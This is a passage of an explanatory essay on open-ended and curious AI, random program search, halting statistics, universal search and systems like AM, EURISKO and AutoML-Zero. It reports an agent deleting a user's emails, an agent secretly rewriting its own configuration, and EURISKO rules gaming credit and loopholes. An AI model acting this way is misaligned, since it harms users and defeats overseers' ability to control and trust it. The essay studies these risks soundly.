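The theorem doesn't say when the disaster will happen, and it might take longer than the age of the universe. The theorem also applies only to agents that meet the standard, and sensible agents may choose not to. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this step never comes.

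At the start, the second action has a 25% chance of already working. Trying it once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is better than the 0.5 from never trying it, so the agent should explore. If the action still fails at step 100, the agent's probability that it will never work rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries it again. The agent may be wrong, but this is the best decision given what it knew. AIXI, an idealised agent that always maximises its expected reward in this way, may stop exploring for the same reason.

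The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that only wants knowledge. Such an agent would have a reason to avoid its own destruction, since it could learn nothing afterwards, but no similar reason to avoid ours. So the theorem doesn't directly refute Musk, but it does show that an agent that never permanently gives up on any possibility, which is one natural meaning of "maximally curious", is not a safe design for a world where some mistakes are irreversible.

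Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a person. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's choices, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because it has only a finite amount to learn, its probability of handing over control goes to zero. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, provided it doesn't look further and further ahead as time passes.

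One experiment put Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps, where an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than the mentor, Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents, and handed control to the mentor on only about 7% of steps. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee isn't completely safe, because it could still walk into a trap while pursuing a reward. It also needs a mentor who knows what is dangerous, and there may be no such mentor in a new area of science.

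### Creativity and control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe a related problem for engineers: programs that search without a fixed goal create a tension between creativity and control. They compare two societies that want to develop the same technology. One lets scientists study anything and publish everything, so it makes fast progress but may also publish instructions for biological weapons. The other has a central agency that decides what scientists work on and share, which is safer but may prevent the discoveries the technology depends on.

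Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the designer wants, what the program rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. Engineers training an image classifier want accuracy and reward it. In an open-ended search, the reward is more like a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good. Evolution, for example, rewarded only survival and reproduction. It produced intelligence, but also people whose desires often don't serve reproduction.

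They suggest it may be desirable for agents to outgrow the goals that shaped them, since art, justice and intellectual life might not exist if people had pursued reproduction as efficiently as possible. However, we are the agents in this example, so it isn't surprising that we approve of our own values. The designers of an open-ended AI would be in evolution's position, and the agents they create might outgrow concern for people.

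The evidence on how well people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in about thirty generations. But attempts to breed bees that made more honey led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia damaged wildlife without controlling the pests they were meant to eat. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest experimenting on harmless systems first. One experiment is to stop a search partway, continue it several times with different random numbers, and measure how far the results diverge. Another is to use novelty search to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing one in which the robot hits a wall. They offer few firm recommendations, because researchers had hardly studied the problem.

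### Safety tests that expire

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that a safety test of an open-ended system can go out of date. Let Rₜ(A) be the harm that an observer expects from an artifact A, given what they know at time t. A test at time t fails to protect people if there are later artifacts A and A′, with A′ coming after A, such that

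Rₜ(A) ≤ ε and Rₜ(A′) > ε

where ε is the most harm they are willing to accept. For example, inspectors might approve a system that designs medicines because its next hundred designs look safe, although a later one could be a poison. By the definition of open-endedness, there will always be later artifacts that are harder to predict, so inspectors can't assume that the ones they tested are typical.

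An unpredictable program can still be harmless. A program that keeps inventing new melodies could surprise us forever without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues accept that novelty and learnability alone don't mean a system will depart from human values. The danger depends on what the system can make or do, which is why they would allow more freedom in art and games than in medicine or robotics.

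They also describe two reported incidents with OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own accounts. In one, the agent had been working for so long that it lost an instruction to ask before acting, and it began deleting its user's emails. In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Neither incident involved a search for novelty, so they are better evidence about agents that run for a long time and can rewrite their own instructions, both of which an open-ended agent would probably do.

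Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. Their main example is OpenClaw's collection of add-on skills, which grew to more than 5,400 while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. One example of safety work falling behind doesn't show that it always must. A better automatic checker could catch more vulnerabilities without slowing anything down, so the trade-off is unavoidable only once the checks are as good as they can be.

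Their proposals include continuous testing, limits on how much each artifact may differ from the last, and overseers that keep learning alongside the system. By this reasoning, an open-ended AI would need more than the testing Musk recently suggested, in which rival companies test each other's models in the week before release, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'*. Those tests could catch a model that already helps people build bombs, but not one that learns to do so a month later.

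Another proposal is to let the system explore only close to behaviour that people know is safe. If the safe region stays fixed, the system will eventually run out of new things to do. If the region grows whenever a new behaviour seems safe, many small steps can take the system a long way from anything people have examined carefully. Somebody therefore has to keep deciding which steps to allow, which gets harder as the system's work becomes more difficult to understand.

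## What randomly chosen programs do

People designed all of these agents and have to keep supervising them. The alternative is to run randomly chosen programs and wait for one that behaves interestingly. How well this would work depends on what ordinary programs do, which is now completely known for one very small kind of program.

### A census of small machines

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) examines every Turing machine with five states and two symbols. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It has an endless tape of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of its five states, labelled A to E. For each state and symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. Every machine starts in state A on a tape full of 0s,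 and halts if it reaches an empty entry in its table.

A table for five states and two symbols has ten entries. Each entry is either empty or contains one of 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 instructions, which gives 21 options per entry and 21¹⁰ = 16,679,880,978,201 possible tables. Each table contains about 44 bits of information, less than six typed characters.

Most of these tables are redundant. Suppose the first entry makes the machine write 0, move right and stay in state A. The machine then reads another 0 and does the same thing forever. The other nine entries are never used, so 21⁹ tables, about 794 billion, behave identically. Renaming states B through E or swapping left and right also makes no difference. Blanchard and colleagues avoided such duplicates by filling in each table only as needed. They started with an empty table, ran the machine until it reached an empty entry, and then tried every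 instruction that could go there. This left 181,385,789 machines.

Blanchard and colleagues wanted to know how long a five-state Turing machine can run before it halts. The record holder, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989, halts after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting, Blanchard's team had to show that each one either halts within that many steps or never halts. They wrote the whole proof in Coq, a language for computer-checked proofs.

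| How the proof settled the machines | Never halt | Halt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop check | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 | 175,373,810 |
| Test for local patterns | 6,005,142 | 0 | 6,005,142 |
| Three tests for more complicated patterns | 6,617 | 0 | 6,617 |
| Running the machine until it halted | 0 | 183 | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Conversion to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 | 24 |
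| All machines | 133,005,895 | 48,379,894 | 181,385,789 |

The loop check settled 96.7% of the machines. It runs a machine for a while, records the state and symbol at each step, and looks for a sequence that occurs twice in a row. If the head is back where it was, the machine will repeat that sequence forever. The same is true if the head was at the same edge of the visited tape both times, because there are only 0s beyond it. About 86% of the loops drift along the tape, and the rest stay in place.

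The machines did not need to run for long. The loop check settled 175,318,263 of them within 130 steps. Of the machines that halt, 99.97% do so within 130 steps, and only 183 run for more than 4,100 steps.

The test for local patterns settled another 3.3%. It lists the short stretches of tape that could occur on either side of the head and adds to the list whenever a move could produce a new combination. If the list stops growing and none of its combinations leads to an empty table entry, the machine can't halt.

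That left 6,837 machines, including 13 that needed individual proofs. One of these, Skelet #1, moves erratically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps and then settles into a loop of 8,468,569,863 steps. Skelet #10 runs two counters, one on each side of the tape, and writes each number as a sum of Fibonacci numbers, such as 17 = 13 + 3 + 1. It would halt if the counters ever got out of sync, but they never do.

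The census counts a machine once however many tables behave the same way, so the 96.7% is not the chance that a random table is dull. In a random table, the first entry has a 4 in 21 chance of keeping the machine in state A, which makes it drift along the blank tape forever, and a 1 in 21 chance of being empty, which makes it halt immediately. Nearly a quarter of the 16.7 trillion tables do one of these two things, but they account for at most three machines in the census. A random sample of tables would therefore probably contain an even higher share of dull machines than the census does.

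How easy a machine is to settle is also only a rough guide to how dull it is. The test for local patterns settled a machine that counts in Fibonacci numbers, and another whose successive tapes form a fractal-looking picture when drawn one below the other. Skelet #1 was very hard to settle, but it ends up in a loop. Still, the machines that the loop check settled within 130 steps are about as dull as programs get, since each soon halts or repeats itself.

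### Stopping soon or never

In the census, a machine that was still running after 4,100 steps had about a 1 in 730,000 chance of ever halting. Calude and Stay argue in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* that something similar is true of programs in general.

Their first theorem assumes that running times follow some probability distribution that a computer can calculate. For any k, we can then calculate a time T such that a program still running at T has a probability of less than 2⁻ᵏ of ever halting. This is because the probabilities of all running times add up to 1, so those beyond some point must add up to very little. If a running time of i steps had a probability of 2⁻ⁱ, for example, all times beyond 20 steps would have a combined probability of about one in a million.

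This result depends almost entirely on the assumed distribution. Nobody can calculate the actual distribution in general, because doing so would solve the halting problem. If we knew exactly how many N-bit programs ever halt, we could run them all until that many had halted, and conclude that the rest never would.

Calude and Stay also prove a result that doesn't need this assumption. If an N-bit program halts, we can describe its running time in only slightly more than N bits, as "run this program and count the steps". Most numbers above roughly 2²ᴺ have no description that short. A program that runs for longer than that can therefore halt only at the exceptional times that do, and these become increasingly rare.

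However, late halting times can be rare among all times even if many programs halt late. There are only 2ᴺ programs of N bits and each halts at most once, so their halting times must be sparse. The 183 slow machines in the census all halt, but at no more than 183 of the 47 million steps after step 4,100. The evidence that a long-running machine will probably never halt comes from the 133 million other machines that were still running.

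The waiting time is also far too long for most purposes. Calude and Stay mention a program of 3,484 bits that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. We would have to run a program that long for more than 2⁶⁹⁰⁰ steps before the theorem applied.

### Machines that fall off the tape

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2005) proves a more definite result about Turing machines whose tape has a left end. The head starts on the leftmost cell, and if it tries to move further left, it falls off and the computation ends. These machines halt by entering a special halt state. As the number of states grows, the share of machines whose head falls off before they repeat a state approaches 100%.

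A machine with very many states is unlikely to repeat one early on. With a million states, it has about a 0.5% chance of entering the same state twice in its first hundred steps. Whenever it enters a new state, it uses a table entry that it has never used before. In a random table, that entry is equally likely to send the head left or right, whatever has happened so far. The head therefore follows a random walk until the machine repeats a state.

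A person who walks like this from the edge of a cliff will eventually fall off with probability 1, by a theorem of George Pólya. The chance of falling is 50% on the first step, 62.5% within three steps and about 92% within a hundred. More than 90% of machines with a million states therefore fall off within a hundred steps, and allowing more steps and states brings the share as close to 100% as we like.

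This gives a simple way to solve the halting problem for almost all of these machines, although no method works for all of them. If we run each machine for as many steps as it has states, nearly all of them will have fallen off by then.

The argument fails for a tape that is endless in both directions, like the one in the census, because the head has nowhere to fall. For such tapes, Hamkins and Miasnikov could settle only the machines that never halt because no entry in their table leads to the halt state. In a machine with n states, each of the 2n entries avoids the halt state with probability n/(n + 1), so the share of these machines is

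(n / (n + 1))²ⁿ → 1/e² ≈ 13.5%

In 2015, it was still an open question whether any method could solve the halting problem for nearly all machines with a two-way tape, according to Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*.

### How the language changes the answer

Langdon and Poli studied a design closer to an ordinary computer in *On Turing complete T7 and MISC F-4 program fitness landscapes* (2005). Their T7 machine has seven instructions: one adds, two jump to another part of the program, and four copy data. The fraction of random T7 programs that halt falls towards zero as programs get longer, roughly in proportion to 1/√L for a program of L instructions. A program a hundred times longer is therefore about ten times less likely to halt. The programs that do halt execute only around √L instructions, or about a thousand for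 a program of a million instructions.

A rough calculation gives the same result. Jumps send the program to random places, so after about √L instructions it has probably returned to one it has already executed, which usually starts a loop. If each instruction has about a 1/L chance of leading to the end of the program, the chance of halting before a loop starts is about √L × 1/L = 1/√L.

In other languages, nearly all programs terminate. *Asymptotically almost all λ-terms are strongly normalizing* (David, Grygiel and colleagues, 2009) compares the λ-calculus and combinatory logic, two minimal programming languages that can compute the same things. As programs get longer, the share that are certain to terminate, whatever order their steps are run in, approaches 100% in the λ-calculus and 0% in combinatory logic. This is because a long random program in combinatory logic almost certainly contains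 any given short program, including one that can run forever, while a long random program in the λ-calculus almost certainly doesn't.

The fraction of random programs that halt depends on how the computer determines where a program ends. In the coin-flipping method that Chaitin uses, the computer detects the end by itself, so no complete program can be the beginning of another. Calude and Stay point out that the fraction of N-bit strings that halt must then approach zero as N grows, because the fractions for all lengths can't add up to more than 1. If the computer instead receives the whole string at once, the fraction stays above some positive number, because part of the string can select a simple program that halts whatever the rest contains.

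| Language | Share of long random programs that halt |
|---|---|
| Turing machines that can fall off the tape | Approaches 0%, or 100% if falling off counts as halting |
| T7 | Approaches 0%, roughly as 1/√L |
| Programs whose end the computer detects | Approaches 0% |
| Programs that the computer receives whole | Stays above some positive number |
| λ-calculus | Approaches 100% |
| Combinatory logic | Approaches 0%, counting only programs certain to terminate |

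Bienvenu and colleagues proved that in languages that give the shortest possible descriptions, to within a fixed number of bits, the fraction of programs of up to n bits that halt does not approach a limit as n grows.

These figures mostly reflect how a language handles things like jumps and the edge of the tape, so we can't use them to tell how common interesting programs are. Hamkins and Miasnikov give the example of C++, in which far more texts contain syntax errors than don't. If we count the faulty texts as programs that do nothing, almost every C++ program does nothing.

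Careful design can prevent a trivial failure like this, but random programs tend to fail in other ways. For example, the machines in the census can't contain syntax errors or fall off the tape, but nearly all of them still halt quickly or loop.

### Three-letter words and whole books

Ventura and Brown make a simpler argument against random search that doesn't involve halting. They define density as the number of good results divided by the number of possible ones. Of the 26³ = 17,576 strings of three letters, 1,340 are words in the Scrabble dictionary, a density of 7.6%. Someone who types three random letters fifty times has a 98% chance of getting at least one word.

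Ventura and Brown's other example is the library in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, which contains every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page and 80 characters to a line. With 26 letters, a space, a comma and a full stop, there are 29¹³¹²⁰⁰⁰ such books. They estimate how many contain only English words by treating a book as 10,933 sentences of twenty five-letter words. About one in a thousand strings of five letters is a word, so the density of sentences is about 0.001²⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁰, and that of books is about (10⁻⁶⁰)¹⁰⁹³³ = 10⁻⁶⁵⁵⁹⁸⁰.

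This estimate is crude because real words vary in length, but no reasonable correction would give someone typing at random a realistic chance. Most of the qualifying books would still be nonsense, because their words would be in random order. The density falls so fast because every part of the book has to be right at once. Success with very short strings is therefore weak evidence about longer ones.

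Choosing programs at random, instead of texts, makes some outputs far more likely. Someone who flips a coin for each digit has a chance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of producing a million zeros. But a 160-bit program can print them, and the chance of producing that program with 160 coin flips is 2⁻¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁸, which is still tiny. Ventura and Brown therefore suggest looking for short programs that produce good work, and in particular work that no short program can produce quickly.

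This helps only if the thing we want has a short program, which an ordinary novel probably doesn't. Even if a program could store English text at one bit per character, a book as long as those in the library would take 1.3 million bits, and the chance of getting them all right at random would be about 10⁻³⁹⁵⁰⁰⁰. Nobody knows the length of the shortest program with a scientist's curiosity.

### Programs that run forever

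A program that kept looking for new things to learn would never halt, so a low halting fraction isn't evidence against random search. Langdon and Poli concluded in *The Halting Probability in von Neumann Architectures* (2006) that at most a vanishingly small fraction of random programs are usable solutions. But they counted a program as usable only if it halts, and such a program is a poor model of one that explores.

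However, most programs that run forever are dull too. The loop check caught 95.5% of the non-halting machines in the census, which leaves about six million. Blanchard and colleagues describe several families of machines that do more than loop. "Bouncers" run back and forth across a pattern that grows steadily. Counters list the whole numbers in base 2, base 3 or even base 3/2. Others draw fractals, or shapes like a double helix. A counter never returns to an earlier tape, but someone who understands how it counts learns nothing more by watching it run.

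A few machines surprised people. One of the project's hundreds of volunteers wrote a separate paper about Skelet #17, the last machine to be solved. The machine keeps a list of numbers on its tape and transforms the list by rules related to Gray code, a way of counting that changes only one digit at a time. Nobody designed it, so searching through all small programs turned up something worth studying. But only about one machine in 14 million needed an individual proof, and the volunteers could find those only because they had spent years writing programs to deal with the rest.

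Larger machines are harder to classify as halting or running forever. In 2025, Blanchard and colleagues reported that about 1,214 of the roughly 33 billion distinct six-state machines remained unsettled. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and keeps multiplying by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It halts only if the odd numbers in this sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. The estimated chance of this is less than 1 in 10²²⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, but nobody had proved that it never happens. Antihydra poses an interesting mathematical problem, but the machine itself only repeats the same calculation.

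### Short rules that make rich patterns

A better objection is that some extremely short programs do produce rich behaviour. The standard examples are the elementary cellular automata, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram studied in the 1980s. Each one is a rule for turning a row of black and white cells into a new row. A cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each combination, so 8 bits specify a rule and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

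If we write 1 for black and 0 for white, Rule 30 turns a single black cell into 111, then 11001, then 1101111, then 110010001, and continues in an irregular pattern of triangles.

Wolfram divided the rules into four classes by what they do to random starting rows. Many of the 256 rules are mirror images or colour swaps of each other, which leaves 88 different rules. The table shows a common classification of these 88, though the classes have no sharp boundaries and other counts differ slightly.

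| Class | Typical behaviour | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All cells become the same colour | 8 | 9.1% |
| 2 | Fixed or repeating patterns | 65 | 73.9% |
| 3 | Irregular patterns that look random | 11 | 12.5% |
| 4 | Moving structures that interact in complicated ways | 4 | 4.5% |

About one rule in six therefore produces something that looks rich. The rate is this high partly because a cellular automaton updates every cell at every step and starts from a random row, while a machine in the census changes one cell at a time on a blank tape. Even so, rich patterns don't need long programs, and how often they appear depends a lot on the language.

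A program can produce a rich-looking pattern without behaving usefully or curiously. The cellular automaton Rule 30 applies the same eight-bit table to its millionth row as to its first. It makes no predictions that it could improve, and it doesn't choose what to do next based on anything it has learned. Much of its output looks random to a simple learner, so an agent rewarded for surprise might watch it forever, as it might watch television static. People have used Rule 30 to generate random numbers, but they had to discover that use.

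Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, which is in class 4, can carry out any computation if its starting row encodes the right program. So if a program with a scientist's curiosity is possible, some starting row would make Rule 110 run it. But finding that row is the same problem as finding the program. Similarly, a laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but filling that memory with random bits doesn't produce a curious program.

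## What it costs to search all programs, and what makes program search work

A searcher can try every program in order of length instead of picking programs at random, and it will eventually reach a curious program if one exists. But a searcher that runs each program to the end will get stuck on the first one that never halts. Leonid Levin found a way to avoid this in 1973.

### Running every program at once

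Levin's method, universal search, runs all programs in parallel but gives shorter ones more time. A program of l bits gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the total, so each extra bit halves its share. No real computer can run infinitely many programs at once, so Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, describe a version that works in phases:

1. In phase k, take every program of up to k bits.
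2. Run each program of l bits for at most 2ᵏ⁻ˡ steps.
3. Stop if one of them produces an answer that passes the test. Otherwise, go on to phase k + 1.

In phase 3, for example, a three-bit program gets one step and a one-bit program gets four. By phase 10, the three-bit program gets 128 steps. A program that never halts can't stall the search, because every phase limits its steps, and a slow program gets more steps in the next phase.

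Suppose the program we want has l bits, and takes t steps to produce its answer and have it checked. Because it gets 2⁻ˡ of the time, it finishes after a total of at most

2ˡ × t

steps, a bound that Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, also gives. Working in phases makes this at most four times larger. If no complete program is the beginning of another, as in Chaitin's coin-flipping method, phase k takes no more than 2ᵏ steps altogether. The program finishes in the first phase where 2ᵏ⁻ˡ is at least t, and 2ᵏ is then less than 2 × 2ˡ × t. All the earlier phases together take less than another 2ᵏ steps.

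The table applies the bound to a program that needs 1,000 steps, on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of a leading supercomputer.

| Length of the program | Time to reach it |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1 millisecond |
| 60 bits | 19 minutes |
| 80 bits | 38 years |
| 100 bits | 40 million years |

A computer a million times faster would reach programs just 20 bits longer in the same time.

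In one sense, no method is much faster than universal search. Levin's *Universal Sequential Search Problems* considers problems whose answers are quick to check, such as filling a grid with numbers when a rule limits which numbers can be neighbours. If some program solves such a problem, universal search takes at most a fixed multiple of that program's time, however large the grid.

But the fixed number is 2ˡ. Schaul and Schmidhuber point out that even a 50-bit program means a slowdown by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and that for some problems the fastest program is probably longer than that. Schmidhuber (2004), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, quotes Levin's joke that only "math nerds" would consider 2⁵⁰⁰ finite.

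Hutter found a way to avoid multiplying by 2ˡ. His algorithm looks for proofs that a program computes the right function within a certain time, and mostly runs the fastest program that has such a proof. For large enough problems, it typically takes about five times as long as that program. But it has to find the proof first, and if the shortest proof is 1,000 bits long, his upper bound on finding it is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps.

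### Typing the digits of π

As with the million zeros, a random program can still be far more likely to produce a given output than random typing is. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution’s Speed* gives the example of the first 15,000 digits of π, which a 133-character C program can print. Typing digits at random would produce that sequence once in 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ tries. Typing 133 characters at random on a keyboard with 95 symbols would produce the program about once in 95¹³³, or 10²⁶³, tries.

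This is an enormous improvement, but the search is still hopeless. A computer that had tried 10¹⁸ programs every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10³⁶. Other programs print the same digits, but even a billion billion of them, all equally short, would only improve the odds to one in 10²⁴⁵.

### Recognising the right program

With π, at least, a computer can compare the output with the known digits. Schmidhuber defines a problem as a procedure that takes any proposed solution and returns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The time t includes this check, so a slow check slows the whole search.

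Suppose a language model judged whether each output was interesting, and each judgement took one second. There are about a trillion strings of 40 bits, so reaching a 40-bit program could take 35,000 years instead of a millisecond. A million copies of the model working in parallel would cut this to about two weeks. But if the model wrongly accepted one dull output in a million, we could still have a million dull outputs to look through.

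Curiosity would take longer to check than that, because a single output is little evidence of it. The tester would have to put each program in a world with something to learn and watch what it did there. Universal search also favours the shortest and fastest program that passes, so any flaw in the test is likely to determine what it finds. If the test rewarded unfamiliar-looking output, the search would find a short pseudorandom number generator long before it found a program that behaved anything like a scientist. Hutter acknowledges that his theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems, and "find an interesting program" is a very poorly specified one.

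### Better odds

For problems that do have a test, searchers can greatly improve on these figures, because they don't have to give a program of l bits a probability of 2⁻ˡ. If they propose the right program with probability P, the search takes about t/P steps, so they can shorten it by giving higher probability to programs that are likely to be right.

Dividing the search into steps also helps. Suppose a program needs ten changes, and a random change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the next one needed. The chance of getting all ten in a row is 1 in 10³⁰. If the searcher can test each change and keep the good ones, it will need about ten thousand tries on average.

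Schaul and Schmidhuber improve the odds by giving short codes to instructions that experts expect to be useful. In one experiment, the task was to decide whether a logical formula could be made true. One existing solver was fast when a solution existed but never halted otherwise, and a slower one handled both cases. They gave a third of the time to the slower solver, a third to one random start of the faster solver, and the rest to its other random starts. This split guaranteed that the combination was never more than three times slower than the better solver. The search was easy because people had already written both programs. Schaul and Schmidhuber think a more general language unavoidably means a larger slowdown, which the designer can reduce only by assuming more in advance.

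The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which Schmidhuber described in 2004, gets some of its assumptions from experience. It spends half its time on programs that begin with its latest successful program. Schmidhuber first trained it to print k 1s followed by k 2s, for every k up to 30, which took about a third of a day on an ordinary PC. Over the next few days, it learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, with up to 30 disks. Solving it with 30 disks takes more than a billion moves. Reusing what it had learned from the 1s and 2s made part of the search a thousand times faster, as if the program it needed were ten bits shorter. Schmidhuber had chosen the tasks and put them in a helpful order.

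### Why AM's changes made sense

Douglas Lenat discovered how much the language matters in the 1970s, when he built AM, a program that invented mathematical concepts. AM started with elementary ideas about sets and 250 rules of thumb for developing them. Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that it rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic.

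*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) explains how AM reached prime numbers. It found that some factorisations were pairs, defined these as a new concept, and examined which numbers had them. Later it added only primes together, found that this gave the even numbers, and proposed Goldbach's conjecture.

*EURISKO* attributes AM's success to the way it stored concepts, though its rules of thumb had at first seemed to deserve the credit. AM stored each concept as a short test written in the programming language Lisp, and invented new concepts by changing the code. For example, the test for a set of sets checks that something is a set and that all its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a test for a list of lists, which also makes sense. Because Lisp has close ties to mathematics, many useful concepts take only a line or two to write, and a small change to one often produces another.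 Lenat came to think AM's success was something of a fluke. As AM built on its discoveries, the definitions grew to half a page, and changing them no longer produced many useful concepts.

Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, concluded that representation is crucial to forming theories, and asked where the meaning of the program's concepts was. Haase's account of how AM found numbers shows why they asked. AM had a rule that replaced every item in a list with the letter T, so that any two lists of the same length became identical. Lenat named these rows of Ts "Numbers". The rule could do nothing more with its results, so AM used it only once. Haase argues that a program can keep making discoveries only if it can use its new concepts as material for more.

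### EURISKO

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, was supposed to invent new rules of thumb as well as new concepts. He first stored each rule as two large blocks of Lisp, one for when to use it and one for what to do. Changing these blocks almost always produced useless rules, and often harmful ones. Over six years, he divided the rules into dozens of labelled parts, each with a narrow purpose, and the average block of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Changes then began to produce useful rules.

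In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts. It rated two hundred of them interesting, and people who later inspected them agreed. Of these, 11 were valuable new rules. When it designed circuits, about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. Lenat thought that if the figure had been one in a billion, the task would have been unsuitable for 1980s computers.

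EURISKO is best known for winning a tournament of a science-fiction war game in 1981. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules. EURISKO simulated battles between fleets, worked out which differences had helped the winner, and used them to guide its next designs. Most players brought about 20 huge ships, but EURISKO brought 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with lots of small weapons. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a different fleet.

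The battles gave EURISKO a clear measure of success, and it often did well on that measure by exploiting the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat admitted that most of its discoveries were loopholes of this kind, with little relevance to real navies.

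He also supplied much of the judgement himself. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he deleted the rules he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and EURISKO 40%.

EURISKO's own ratings were less reliable. One of its rules quickly earned almost the highest possible score because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a promising conjecture. Lenat took a while to find the cause. EURISKO could rewrite nearly all its own code, including any safeguard against false credit, so Lenat had to add a small section that it couldn't change.

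### One change at a time

A combination lock with ten digits has ten billion settings. If the lock clicks whenever a dial reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most a hundred tries. Quanta Magazine makes a similar point about proteins. A medium-sized protein is a chain of about 300 amino acids, with 20 possibilities for each, so there are 20³⁰⁰ possible chains. Natural selection narrowed down the possibilities as it went instead of trying whole chains at random, which is why creationists are wrong to argue that evolution could never have found the right one.

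Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, measured how much selection helps. They searched for programs that learn from examples and use only mathematical operations typically taught by the end of high school. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions, and one to learn from the correct answers.

The first experiments used very simple tasks, and made the search easier by fixing program length and allowing only the operations needed. Even so, only one random program in 10⁷ learned a straight-line relationship better than a standard hand-written method. For another task almost as simple, good programs were as rare as one in 10¹².

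Their evolutionary method keeps a population of programs. At each step it picks a few at random, copies the best one with a small random change, and removes the oldest program. On the straight-line task, evolution was five times as efficient as random search. This probably understates its advantage, because Real and colleagues counted at most one success from each run of evolution. The gap grew as the tasks got harder. On tasks with curved relationships, evolution found a small neural network, while random search found nothing.

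The programs that evolution found depended on how many tasks they were scored on. When programs were scored on a single task, evolution wrote the answer to that task into the program. With a hundred tasks that had different answers, evolution had to find a program that could learn, and it rediscovered backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks.

In the main experiment, the programs started out empty and had to sort small photographs into two categories. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program did better on new pairs of categories than a simple neural network designed by people. The best program scored 84.1% on a final test, compared with 82.2% for the simple network. The search ran on ten thousand processes, each able to try thousands of programs a second. Over five days, that comes to roughly 10¹³ programs or more. People chose the operations, the photographs and the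 measure of accuracy.

### When selection is worth the trouble

Stimpson (2011), in *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, evolved programs that sort lists of numbers and counted how many random programs worked without evolution. Each generation had 20 programs, so we can compare how many programs evolution and random search each had to try. In the table, the high-level language has a single instruction for a loop, while the low-level one builds loops from simpler instructions.

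| Language | Random programs per working one | Programs tried by evolution (typical run) |
|---|---|---|
| High-level, 2 variables | 760 | 4,840 |
| High-level, 20 variables | 474,000 | 212,000 |
| Low-level, 2 variables | 31 million | 699,000 |

Evolution was worse than random guessing when working programs were common, but about 44 times better when they were rare. Switching to a language of low-level instructions made evolution take 144 times as many generations.

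The number of generations grew roughly as 1/√D, where D is the fraction of random programs that work. If working programs become a hundred times rarer, evolution takes about ten times as many generations. In terms of universal search, this roughly halves the number of bits, which makes the search much shorter but still exponentially long. The pattern was only approximate, and it failed when Stimpson varied the length of the programs, so it may not hold for large programs.

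Selection also relies on partial successes having some value. Stimpson scored programs by how nearly sorted their lists were. Evolution was unusually slow in another of his languages, and he suspected that the scoring was the cause. One instruction put two numbers in the right order, which immediately improved the score. Replacing part of a nearly finished loop with that instruction could therefore raise a program's score, even though the program needed the loop to sort the whole list.

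### Programs that copy themselves

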